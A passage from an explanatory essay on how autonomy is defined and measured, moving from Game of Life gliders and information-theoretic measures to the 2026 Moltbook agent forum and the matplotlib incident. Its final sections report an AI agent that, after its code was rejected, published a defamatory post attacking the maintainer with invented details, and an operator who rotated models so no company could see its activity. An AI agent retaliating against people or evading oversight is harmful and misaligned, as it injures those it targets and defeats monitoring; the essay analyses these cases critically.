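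Beer acknowledges that the definition still involves choices. His six classes assume that it matters which way a glider points and whether it is left-handed or right-handed. But a glider cannot detect either, so he thinks its own states are arguably only two, wedge and rocket. The six classes then become four, because carrying on and both ways of turning back all change a wedge into a rocket. The turn is the most striking event to an observer, but it leaves the glider in the same state as carrying on would.

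The observer also partly decides what counts as survival. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul start from a glider's organisation, a network of 352 small processes that enable one another, and derive the limits within which the glider survives. They treat any disruption of this network as the end of the glider, but point out that the limits would be different if they allowed the network to break up briefly and re-form. Players have built devices that seem to turn gliders round, but in every case Beer had examined by 2014, the device destroys the glider and makes a new one a few generations later. A player can say that the glider turned, and Beer can say that a new one replaced it, even though they agree on the state of every cell.

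Maturana and Varela would say that a glider "knows" the surroundings that change it without destroying it. Beer admits that this is an unusual use of the word and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. Di Paolo has objected that self-production gives a system only survival or destruction, with nothing better or worse in between. Beer replies that a glider's state affects what it can survive next, since it withstands 72,440 surroundings as a wedge and only 22,496 as a rocket. That is true, but an undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes whatever the danger, and nothing in it works to keep it in the safer one, so it falls short of the self-regulation that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

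Beer could be so thorough because he knew the one rule that governs the glider's world and could see every cell. But his complete count covers only a single generation. Following a glider for longer requires including the next ring of 32 cells, which raises the number of possible surroundings to 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. A computer testing a million per second would need about 2,300 years to try them all, so he examined only a sample.

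## Simulated automata: measuring autonomy from the states of the system

Beer could test a glider in every possible environment, but he still had to decide where the glider ended and what counted as its survival. A formula for calculating autonomy from the recorded states of a simulated world might leave the observer less to decide. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) tentatively proposed one in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*. They were surprised that hardly anyone had tried before, since many disciplines treat autonomy as a basic concept.

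### Predicting a system from its own past

The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it lands, and a coin with two heads has none. *H(X | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once we know *Y*.

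Let *S* be a system's present state, *S′* its next state and *E* the history of its environment. The measure is

A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E).

The term *H(S′ | E)* is large when the environment's history leaves the system's next state uncertain. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this part of the measure non-heteronomy. The subtraction accounts for self-determination, the degree to which the system's present state determines its next one. A puppet scores zero because its strings fully determine its movements. A system that tosses a coin at every step also scores zero, because knowing its present state doesn't help predict the next toss.

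Another measure ignores the environment:

A* = H(S′) − H(S′ | S).

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A* for a system that cannot influence its environment, and *A\** for one that controls its environment completely. Under complete control, the environment's history only reflects the system's actions, so discounting that history would discount the system's contribution.

### One bit, two scores

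Suppose a system and its environment each consist of a single bit. One toss of a fair coin sets both bits to 0 or both to 1, and from then on both flip at every step. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the system's next state. If she learns its present state, she can predict the next one with certainty, so

A* = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

But the environment's bit would have told her just as much. Once she knows it, the system's own bit adds nothing, so

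A = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

Both calculations are correct. The system and the environment share one bit of information, which *A\** credits to the system and *A* to the environment. The record cannot settle which of them deserves the credit, because several ways of wiring the two bits would produce the same record. To distinguish them, a researcher could set the system's bit by a new coin toss, leave the environment's bit alone, and see how much the toss reveals about the system's next state:

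| Wiring | What the toss reveals |
|---|---|
| Each bit flips itself | 1 bit |
| The environment flips itself, and the system takes the opposite of the environment's last state | 0 bits |
| The system flips itself, and the environment takes the opposite of the system's last state | 1 bit |
| Each takes the opposite of the other's last state | 0 bits |

Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure along these lines, for cases in which the researcher knows how system and environment interact. Like fortified ascription, it draws on the mechanism as well as the behaviour. The last wiring in the table still raises a question, because the system influences itself through its surroundings, as people do when they leave themselves notes. A researcher who looks only one step ahead will miss this influence, since the toss has no effect on the system's next state but the environment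 passes it back, and it determines the state after that.

A further problem arises when a system's next state depends jointly on its current state and its environment. For example, a lamp might have a button that switches it between on and off, with a 50% chance that someone presses it in any given second. Knowing only whether the lamp is on doesn't help us predict whether it will be on a second later, so *A\** is 0. Knowing only whether someone is pressing the button doesn't help either. If we know both, we can predict the lamp's next state perfectly, so *A* is 1 bit. That seems too high, since the lamp changes only when someone presses the button. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases we can't attribute the causation to the system or the environment alone.

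### Ninety-seven automata on a path

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares these measures with others from graph theory, information theory and the study of causation. For the comparison, Albantakis used simulated evolution to produce automata that performed the same task with different wiring.

Each automaton had four or five sensors, three motor units, and up to four hidden units between them. Every unit was either on or off. Mutations changed the connections and the rules by which units responded, and selection favoured automata that followed a winding path. A symbol at each bend indicated whether to turn left or right.

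The task had three versions. In the easiest, each of two symbols always meant the same direction. In the second, the two meanings changed at random between trials, so an automaton did best if it found out what the symbols meant and remembered it. The third worked like the second but with four symbols. Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each version and took one automaton from each final generation. All 50 automata from the easiest version completed all the training paths, as did 31 from the second and 16 from the third, which gave her 97 automata to compare. All 97 also completed two new paths. Two of the 16 from the third version had no working sensor for the symbols and had evolved another way to get round the bends.

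She sorted the measures by the aspect of autonomy they capture:

| Aspect | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | How far do the automaton's own states determine its next ones? | *A*, *A\** and their causal versions |
| Closure | Does the automaton form a unit distinct from its environment? | Loops in the wiring, flow of information from the environment, integrated information |
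| Agency | How far do internal units cause its movements? | The hidden units' share in the causes of each motor state |

Integrated information, written Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Φ measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another in ways that cutting the system in two would destroy. If signals pass from some parts to others but never return, Φ is zero.

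When Albantakis calculated *A* from recordings, using the last four sensor readings as the environment's history, the automata scored close to 0 on the easiest version of the task and about 1 bit on the other two. That bit is probably the memory of what the symbols meant in that trial. Automata evolved for the same version scored almost the same, whatever their wiring, so *A* mainly reflected what the task required.

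For the causal version of the measure, she put the units into every possible state and calculated what would follow. The resulting scores varied considerably between automata that had solved the same version of the task. Setting the units directly includes states and connections that the task never used and that a recording would miss.

The measures of closure also gave conflicting results. One of them, the difference *A\* − A*, is meant to show how far a system models its environment. It is 1 bit for the flipping bits and −1 for the lamp. Neither this measure nor the flow of information from the environment was clearly correlated with Φ. The measure of agency was not correlated with any other measure of autonomy. In one automaton from the easiest version, the hidden units contributed a lot to the movements, yet it had little self-determination and a Φ of zero. Another had moderate self-determination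 even though its hidden units contributed little. A single autonomy score for these automata would therefore have combined properties that do not vary together.

### Whether wiring should count

Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave the same way but differ widely in autonomy. Her 97 automata are imperfect evidence for this, because they completed the same paths by different strategies. The variation in their causal scores may therefore come partly from differences in behaviour as well as wiring.

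*Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) made a cleaner comparison by examining all 40,320 systems of three on/off units in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Some of these systems cycle through all eight possible states. These are equally predictable from outside, and each scores the maximum of 3 bits on *A\**, but they differ in Φ, which is zero for some of them.

A three-digit binary counter, for example, counts from 000 to 111 and then starts again. The last digit flips at every step regardless of the other two, so the counter does not form a whole by this standard. Other systems also cycle through eight states but have connections that lead from each unit to the others and back, and these can score above zero.

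The two systems would work equally well as clocks, so someone interested in operational autonomy has no reason to prefer either. The difference matters to people who think an autonomous system must be a unified whole, a view Albantakis describes as widely acknowledged. Even they could measure unity in other ways. Φ is precise, but the case for using it to measure unity depends on the theory behind it.

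The measures also differ in how they treat memory. In a 2009 research report for the Max Planck Society, Bertschinger found autonomy and memory closely related. But an automaton learned the meaning of its symbols through its sensors, so a tester who included a longer history of sensor readings could already infer the meaning from them, and the bit that *A* credits to the automaton might disappear. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, *A* may capture only random noise in the system's units. A woman who refuses a loan because of what happened to her father would lose autonomy by this measure as soon as we knew her biography. Albantakis thinks discounting memory can be reasonable for some purposes, but that it shouldn't be discounted altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

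### Searching for the boundary

All these scores assume that somebody has already separated the system from its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues had taken this separation for granted, but came to doubt that it was as unproblematic as it seemed. As with the thermostat, whether we judge a system autonomous can depend on where we draw its boundary.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose to find an individual's boundaries by calculation. They imagine visitors to another planet who don't know what its living things look like. The visitors measure everything they can over time, group the measurements in different ways, and keep the groups that carry information from their past into their future. By this measure, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as a body contains cells.

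An automatic procedure for identifying individuals might help with cases such as viruses. A virus can replicate and adapt, but it relies on the cell it infects for most of what it needs to copy itself. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that the virus is one small part of a composite individual. They also consider whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals only in human perception, which an automatic procedure could be used to test.

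Albantakis and Tononi want to establish in an "observer-independent manner" whether some elements form a whole. In their approach, a researcher calculates Φ for every subset of the units and takes the subset with the highest value as the system. Three units have 2³ − 1 = 7 subsets, and 20 units have about a million. For each subset, the researcher must also try the possible ways of dividing it into parts. The grid of 100 by 100 cells on which the glider moved has about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ subsets, so nobody could search them all. A search among fixed sets of cells would also lose the glider after a few generations, because it moves to new cells.

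A search also needs a score to maximise, and different scores can select different boundaries. The example of the flipping bits has three candidates: the system's bit, the environment's bit, and the pair. *A\** gives each of them 1 bit, so the three tie. *A* gives each single bit 0 and the pair 1 bit, because there is nothing outside the pair to predict it. A search that used *A* would therefore select the whole world as the autonomous system. If each bit flips itself, Φ for the pair is zero, because a cut between the bits would lose no information.

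*Hybrid Life* (2022) describes a refinement by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who scramble the information that a candidate system shares with its surroundings to identify the information it needs to keep existing. A bacterium would starve if its internal state no longer matched where the food was, but a stone would be unaffected. This gives a reason to prefer one boundary to another, but only after the researcher has defined what it means for the system to exist.

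With an exhaustive search, the researcher doesn't have to specify the system in advance, but still chooses what to measure, how finely, over what period, and which score to maximise. Two researchers who make the same choices will find the same boundary, whereas they might draw different ones by eye.

### An agent that instructs itself

Albantakis's automata did not build or repair themselves, and she excludes self-maintenance from her comparison. Di Paolo and Iizuka think that anyone who leaves it out will misunderstand autonomy, and they built a simulated agent to show how this happens.

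The agent moves left and right under falling shapes. Di Paolo and Iizuka first evolved it to catch circles and avoid diamonds when an external signal was 0, and to do the reverse when the signal was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time over a wide range of sizes. They then replaced the external signal with two artificial neurons that oscillate until the agent sees something. The oscillation then settles at a high or a low value, depending on where it was in its cycle at that moment. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, and an onlooker might call it capricious.

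Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that the agent is autonomous, although it seems to set its own goals based on both its internal state and what it sees. The two neurons could just as well be in another room and send their signal by remote control. They belong to the agent only because the designer says so, which makes the agent a "system by convention".

Distance alone can't be what matters, because one could also imagine moving part of a person's brain to another room and connecting it by radio. The argument is more convincing if it rests on how the parts depend on one another. The two neurons would keep oscillating without the rest of the agent, and the rest would keep catching shapes if someone supplied the signal by hand. The neurons and the network that controls the agent also don't form a single whole under a measure like Φ, because the neurons send signals to the network but receive nothing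 back except through the agent's movements and what it then sees.

Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy is a matter of how a system is organised rather than a function that can be added as a module. In a model they prefer, a wheeled robot can approach either of two lights, A or B. For each light, there is a range in which the robot's neurons should fire. When their activity leaves these ranges, the connections between the neurons change until it returns. They presented both lights 100 times. The robot went to B about 25 times, then to A about 35 times, and then changed again, although it had no module for choosing.

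They also restarted the robot from the same internal state with the lights in other places. At some points in the series, it approached its preferred light almost wherever the light was. Around the times its preference changed, its choice depended on where the lights were. Di Paolo and Iizuka see this alternation between commitment and openness as a step towards autonomy, though they don't call the robot autonomous. The designers fixed the ranges, and the robot's body would stay intact even if its preferences broke down.

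They think it is not fruitful to ask how much of a behaviour comes from internal conditions and how much from external ones, because all behaviour depends on both at once. This counts against measures like *A*. The lamp supports them, since its next state depends on both and one can't say how much each contributes. But part of their objection is that a single score for the whole series would hide the robot's changes between commitment and openness, and separate scores for different periods might reveal those changes. Their own test, which varied the positions of the lights and recorded whether the choice changed, also measures how much the environment determines behaviour at a given time.

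### A Turing machine that maintains itself

Di Paolo and Iizuka belong to enactivism, a school that grew out of Varela's work and connects the mind with how living things maintain themselves. Enactivists have often assumed that computers are heteronomous, meaning that something outside them sets their laws. *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (Villalobos and Dewhurst, 2018) challenges this assumption by applying enactivism's own classical criteria for autonomy to a Turing machine.

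A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A finite table specifies what the head writes and which way it moves, depending on the symbol and the head's present state. Villalobos and Dewhurst consider a physical machine of this kind and argue that it meets two criteria. One is structural determinism, meaning that a system's own structure determines how it changes, even when something outside triggers the change. The other is operational closure. The machine's operation forms a loop, because what the head writes affects what it will read later, and what it reads affects what it writes.

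Structural determinism doesn't distinguish the machine from much else, since a window's structure also determines how it breaks when a stone hits it. The case for the machine's autonomy therefore depends mainly on closure, and enactivists can reply that closure is not enough without precariousness. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) require both in *The Problem of Meaning*, as do Di Paolo and Iizuka. If the head stops, the marks stay on the tape, and if someone removes the tape, the head does not decay. The head and tape affect what each other does, but unlike a cell's membrane and reactions, they don't keep each other in existence.

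Villalobos and Dewhurst anticipate the point and suggest that one could design a precarious Turing machine. The main memory of an ordinary computer is already similar, since each bit is lost within a fraction of a second unless a circuit keeps rewriting it. But that circuit does not depend on the bits it preserves. For every part of the machine to meet the condition, the head would also have to deteriorate unless the tape held the right symbols, for instance because those symbols controlled the head's repair.

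Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition doesn't rule out such a machine. They think a designer could create the conditions in which an autonomous system forms itself. The argument therefore shows that being a computer does not exclude constitutive autonomy. It also shows that the classical criteria require little without precariousness, since the machine Villalobos and Dewhurst tried them on doesn't maintain itself at all.

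### A simulation and what it simulates

A physical Turing machine can at least wear out, but it is less clear whether something that exists only inside a program can be autonomous. If autonomy is a pattern of organisation, a simulation could have it, just as a simulated calculator really adds. But if autonomy requires matter that holds itself together, then, like a simulated storm that makes nobody wet, a simulation can only represent it.

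The glider is the simplest candidate because, according to *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, its network of processes satisfies an interpretation of self-production and self-individuation. The preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) attributes self-determination to autonomous dynamics and tries out ways to measure it in the Game of Life. A glider can also seem precarious, since a live cell on its own dies in the next generation. However, the abstract of *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* describes the glider as a "simple concrete model" for Maturana and Varela's theory, and a model need not be an example of what it models.

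Pausing the computer stops the glider and everything else in its world. The equivalent for a cell would be stopping time for both the cell and its surroundings, which would not harm it. One could object that a glider carries on after a year's pause whereas a cell would be dead, but this compares stopping the glider's whole world with stopping only the cell.

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, report a better objection from Alvaro Moreno's group in San Sebastián. Molecules are active by themselves and can combine into new kinds of activity, while the material structures that support a simulation are passive. The glider maintains a pattern of live and dead cells but does nothing to keep the cells themselves working. The hardware does that, and the computer updates an empty corner of the grid by the same rule as the corner with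 the glider in it. The glider can therefore be called autonomous only within the grid.

Froese and Di Paolo accept that this kind of simulation does not produce living things, but think it might produce other forms of constitutive autonomy, for example in the activity of a nervous system. The obstacle they see is that a researcher who evolves simulated agents normally decides beforehand what counts as one agent, so the agents cannot have established their own boundaries. They therefore suggest evolving only a medium in which individuals might form, then checking case by case whether any have. The result in their own model did not meet all their criteria.

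In *Generative models of living development*, Yin and Wu (2026) take the cautious side, arguing that labelling a variable in an artificial system "energy" or "pain" does not give the system a stake in anything. For that, the variable must help maintain the system's working organisation, constrain what the system does in several areas, make the system vulnerable to disturbance, and remain open to change through the system's own history. Even then, they would ascribe only a functional concern to the system and leave open whether it feels anything.

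Many simulated creatures fail the first condition of this test. Suppose a program gives each creature an energy score, subtracts a point for every move, and deletes any creature that reaches zero. The creatures search for food, and onlookers say that they are trying to stay alive. If the programmer removes the line of code that deletes them, they keep moving and searching even with a score of minus 50, because none of their processes needs energy to run.

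## Moltbook and the matplotlib agent: who was acting

A programmer can delete a line of code to find out whether a simulated creature needs its energy score. Outsiders could not run a similar test on the AI agents that people released onto the internet in early 2026. They could see what an agent posted and when, but not its instructions or its owner's messages, which stayed on the owner's computer.

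Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that runs continuously on its owner's machine and lets a language model carry out tasks there and online. An OpenClaw agent has these main parts:

- The language model produces the text and the commands. The owner chooses the model and can replace it at any time.
- A persona file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character in plain English. The standard version invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is.
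- A scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist, so nobody has to prompt it.

Moltbook, a forum for such agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Officially, only agents can post there, and more than 150,000 registered within three days. Some posts discussed whether the agents were conscious, others were manifestos against humanity, and one announced a religion called Crustafarianism, with imagery of crustaceans and moulting. Screenshots spread quickly, and many people took the posts for the machines' own thoughts. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

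A language model's statements about itself are weak evidence about its states, and on Moltbook it was unclear whether the models had even come up with the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists the early doubts. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access the forum's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

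### Telling a schedule from a person

Li, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate the agents' activity from their owners' by the timing of the posts. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they have time or an idea. Li measures the unevenness by the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ,

where *μ* is the mean gap between an account's posts and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean.

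Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours, so the mean gap is 4 hours for both. The first account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. The second account's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours, so the standard deviation is about 6.64 hours and the coefficient is about 1.66. Li would attribute the first pattern to a schedule and the second to a person.

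Li applied this to the posts from the forum's first fourteen days:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The shares cover only accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely for Li to classify.

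Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the forum:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Drop in the theme's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
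| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold |

None of the themes clearly began with an autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the famous posts were probably human performances staged through AI. But the lack of a clearly autonomous starter is only weak evidence that people started the themes, because 15.3% of the accounts in Li's sample counted as autonomous. If the four classifiable themes had started with accounts drawn at random from that sample, the chance that none of the four was autonomous would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

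Li treats a drop of more than half after the shutdown as a sign that people had been keeping a theme going. But Li explains the almost fourfold drop in the "my human" theme differently. The forum's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and Li thinks the shutdown interrupted these suggestions. If a theme can decline that much for another reason, the other declines are weak evidence of human effort. More than 37,000 new accounts also appeared after the first ten days or so, and they may have posted about other topics.

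The wording of the first posts doesn't settle who was acting either. The first post on consciousness compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the agents ran on trained language models, which write that kind of text easily.

### The shutdown as a check

Li checks the method mainly against the forum's shutdown. After the security breach, the forum went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and cancelled every agent's login key. When it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li reasons that people who were steering their agents logged them back in quickly, while agents left to their schedules stayed logged out until their owners noticed.

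Every agent needed a person to log it in again, so the speed of its return shows how attentive its owner was. An attentive owner can log an agent in within minutes and then leave it alone for a week.

Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that regular accounts made up 47.9% of active accounts in the first three days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. The two sets of figures could both be right, since one covers six hours and the other three days. But Li explains the second set by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation. The order of return isn't evidence for the method if either order would have counted in its favor.

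The shutdown may even have produced some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for the whole fourteen days, except during a 44-hour shutdown. It then has 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap is about 4.54 hours and the standard deviation about 4.62, so

CoV ≈ 4.62 / 4.54 ≈ 1.02.

Li's method would count this agent as human-influenced, even though its owner only logged it back in. Every account that posted before and after the shutdown has the same long gap in its record. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, many accounts that came back promptly would probably look irregular, whoever was running them.

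The dates are uncertain too. In the method section, Li writes that the forum was offline from 31 January to 3 February, and the start and end times given are nearly 68 hours apart. A 44-hour outage would fit if the forum closed a day later, as Li writes in the introduction. But Li also counts 101 comments from four busy accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline under either set of dates. Li says the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may still contain errors.

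### Irregular machines and regular people

An agent can post at irregular intervals without any human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores about 0.71, which Li would call unclear. It would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. An agent that reacts to events arriving independently at random scores about 1, and one that reacts to bursts of events scores higher.

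In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days and examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end. Ninety-nine of these had irregular timing, but their median gaps between actions were under four minutes. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do by hand. They conclude that these agents were automated programs working in bursts.

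Their figures don't directly test Li's percentages, because they counted comments as well as posts and classed an agent as irregular at 0.7 or above. But the figures do show that irregular timing doesn't have to come from a person at a keyboard. They also put the standard heartbeat at 30 minutes, whereas Li looked for a rhythm of four hours or more.

People can also be behind very regular activity. Li found four accounts that had written 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this precision as a sign that one operator was running all four by script. Yet Li's main analysis treats regular timing as evidence of autonomy, though Li concedes that a careful operator could schedule prompts every four hours.

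Li had expected the timing to agree with two other signs of human influence, promotional or task-like wording in the posts and the kind of Twitter account the agent's owner had. Neither was significantly associated with the timing. Li concludes that each sign picks up a different aspect of human influence. That may be so, but we would see the same result if timing had little to do with human influence. Testing which explanation is right would require posts whose origin is already known, and Li acknowledges that the study has none.

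A fortified ascription, in Rohde and Stewart's sense, needs a hypothesis about the mechanism and a test that the hypothesis could fail. Li has a clear hypothesis that a schedule produces some posts and a person produces the others. But even a perfect test would show only who decided when to post, and not who chose the content. A person might tell an agent to preach Crustafarianism at every heartbeat for a week, and its posts would be regular even though a person had chosen their message. Another person might wake an agent at odd hours and tell it only to write whatever it liked.

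The forum's operators also influenced what the agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent with Moltbook installed downloads a checklist from the forum's server at every heartbeat and works through it. They identified six changes to the instruction files across 41 archived snapshots. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the checklist around 1 March. The agents mostly ignored advice to vote for good posts until voting became a step on the checklist.

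These changes are close to interventions, although nobody held everything else on the forum constant. They suggest that an agent could work for days without its owner and still follow a list that a stranger could rewrite overnight. It would be operationally autonomous in carrying out the steps, but not in choosing them.

The checklist may also explain why the forum looked so much like a society. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Among posts that received comments, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds. Most of the agents commenting were only doing the next thing on the checklist, but a reader who saw thousands of comments under a post could easily imagine a lively debate.

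### The agent that attacked a programmer

It is easier to look for a person directing one agent than for people directing 55,000. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The change was a small speed improvement that answered a request the project had labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because the project requires that a human understand any new code.

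The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, called it prejudice, and presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

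Shambaugh first looked at the timing, as Li had. In a later post, he reports that the account was active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The account was active at regular intervals day and night, which he considers good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The timing is good evidence that a program was doing the work, since people need to sleep. But it doesn't show what the operator did in those eight hours. Typing "write something nasty about him" takes a few seconds and would leave the rest of the pattern unchanged. Shambaugh accepts that the timing leaves this open. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but thought the result mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them. An agent that often replies to people can pick up their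 daily rhythm.

### The operator's statement

In mid-February, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. Shambaugh quotes much of the statement. The operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and rotated between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, to blog about its work often, and to set its own reminders for nearly everything.

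According to the statement, the operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. One sentence in the published text reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a "not" is missing. Nobody has verified the statement. The AI Incident Database, which reprints Shambaugh's post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), still has "Allegedly" in its title for the incident.

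Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent.

Much of his evidence suggests that a model composed the attack, which counts against the last explanation. The agent published two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with signs of research and typical features of AI writing. The posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has curly ones and spelling mistakes. But this evidence doesn't help to choose between the other two explanations, because it would look the same whether or not somebody had asked for the attack.

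Shambaugh has weaker evidence about whether the operator gave an order. The operator denies it, but has an obvious reason to. The agent wrote that its operator had corrected it only after the attack, but in the same comments it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against trusting them much. He thinks a troll would probably have attacked more people and not apologised. On the other hand, the operator could have sent messages at any time, left the agent running for six days afterwards, and has published no logs. A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh suspects that outsiders created it.

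His case for the 5% cites Li's figure as an estimate that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li's figure is the share of accounts with uneven posting times, counting only accounts with five or more posts. Uneven timing could come from an occasional prompt or from no human influence at all. As such a figure is repeated, people may mistake an uncertain inference for an observation.

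A complete log of the messages between operator and agent would be much more informative than another analysis of timestamps. Without one, researchers could still give many copies of the agent the same persona file, reject the same code from each, and count how many publish an attack. This would show whether such an attack needs an order, though not what happened in February. The researchers would have to guess which model to use, since the operator kept switching models.

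### Whether it was playing a role

If the operator is telling the truth, nobody intervened while the agent wrote the attack, so it had operational autonomy in writing it. Someone might still say the attack wasn't the agent's own act, since the model was only playing the part in its persona file.

The file begins by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, and not let humans or AI intimidate it. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mostly for how tame it is. It includes "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule", and it has none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get a model to misbehave.

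So the role did not dictate the attack. An agent with the same file could have defended its code forcefully without attacking Shambaugh's character, and it would have followed the file more closely. But the role may well have made an attack more likely. If researchers deleted the line about not standing down and the attacks stopped, they would know that the line made a difference. If the attacks continued under a modest, polite persona, they would have more reason to look for the cause in the model.

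It's also unclear who wrote the role. The misspelled lines look human to Shambaugh, while others read like AI text. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added to the file. If the agent added it, the agent partly shaped the character it went on to play, although earlier instructions and whatever it had read would have influenced what it wrote. The operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook.

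Shambaugh considers the question "true but irrelevant". If a man breaks into your house, he writes, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. He is right about the harm. The attack on him was real whatever role the agent was playing, just as an actor who stabs someone on stage has really stabbed him. But both burglars are people who decided to break in, and the actor has his own reasons for taking the part, such as money or applause. We don't know whether there is anyone behind the language model's role with reasons of their own.

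### Sampling and choosing

Two recent papers give very different accounts of what would make such an act a system's own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action, and those states must make the difference to what it does. List argues that AI systems could meet these conditions but doesn't decide whether any current one does.

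List adapts Dennett's intentional stance. List thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer by defining it through successful prediction, so he treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. Calling a system an agent can therefore be wrong even if it helps predict what the system does.

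In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, argues that language models can't be responsible for anything. A responsible agent, he says, must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires that its states mean something to it and that it can regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models meet neither requirement. In his view, their states are like the reading on a thermometer, which means "22 degrees" only to the people who use it, and a wrong reading is a fault in the thermometer rather than a mistake it has made.

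Keshet's title refers to how models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a random draw usually selects one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving an angry reply and a 70% chance of giving a polite one. If it gives the angry reply, Keshet says this is chance and not a decision, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act.

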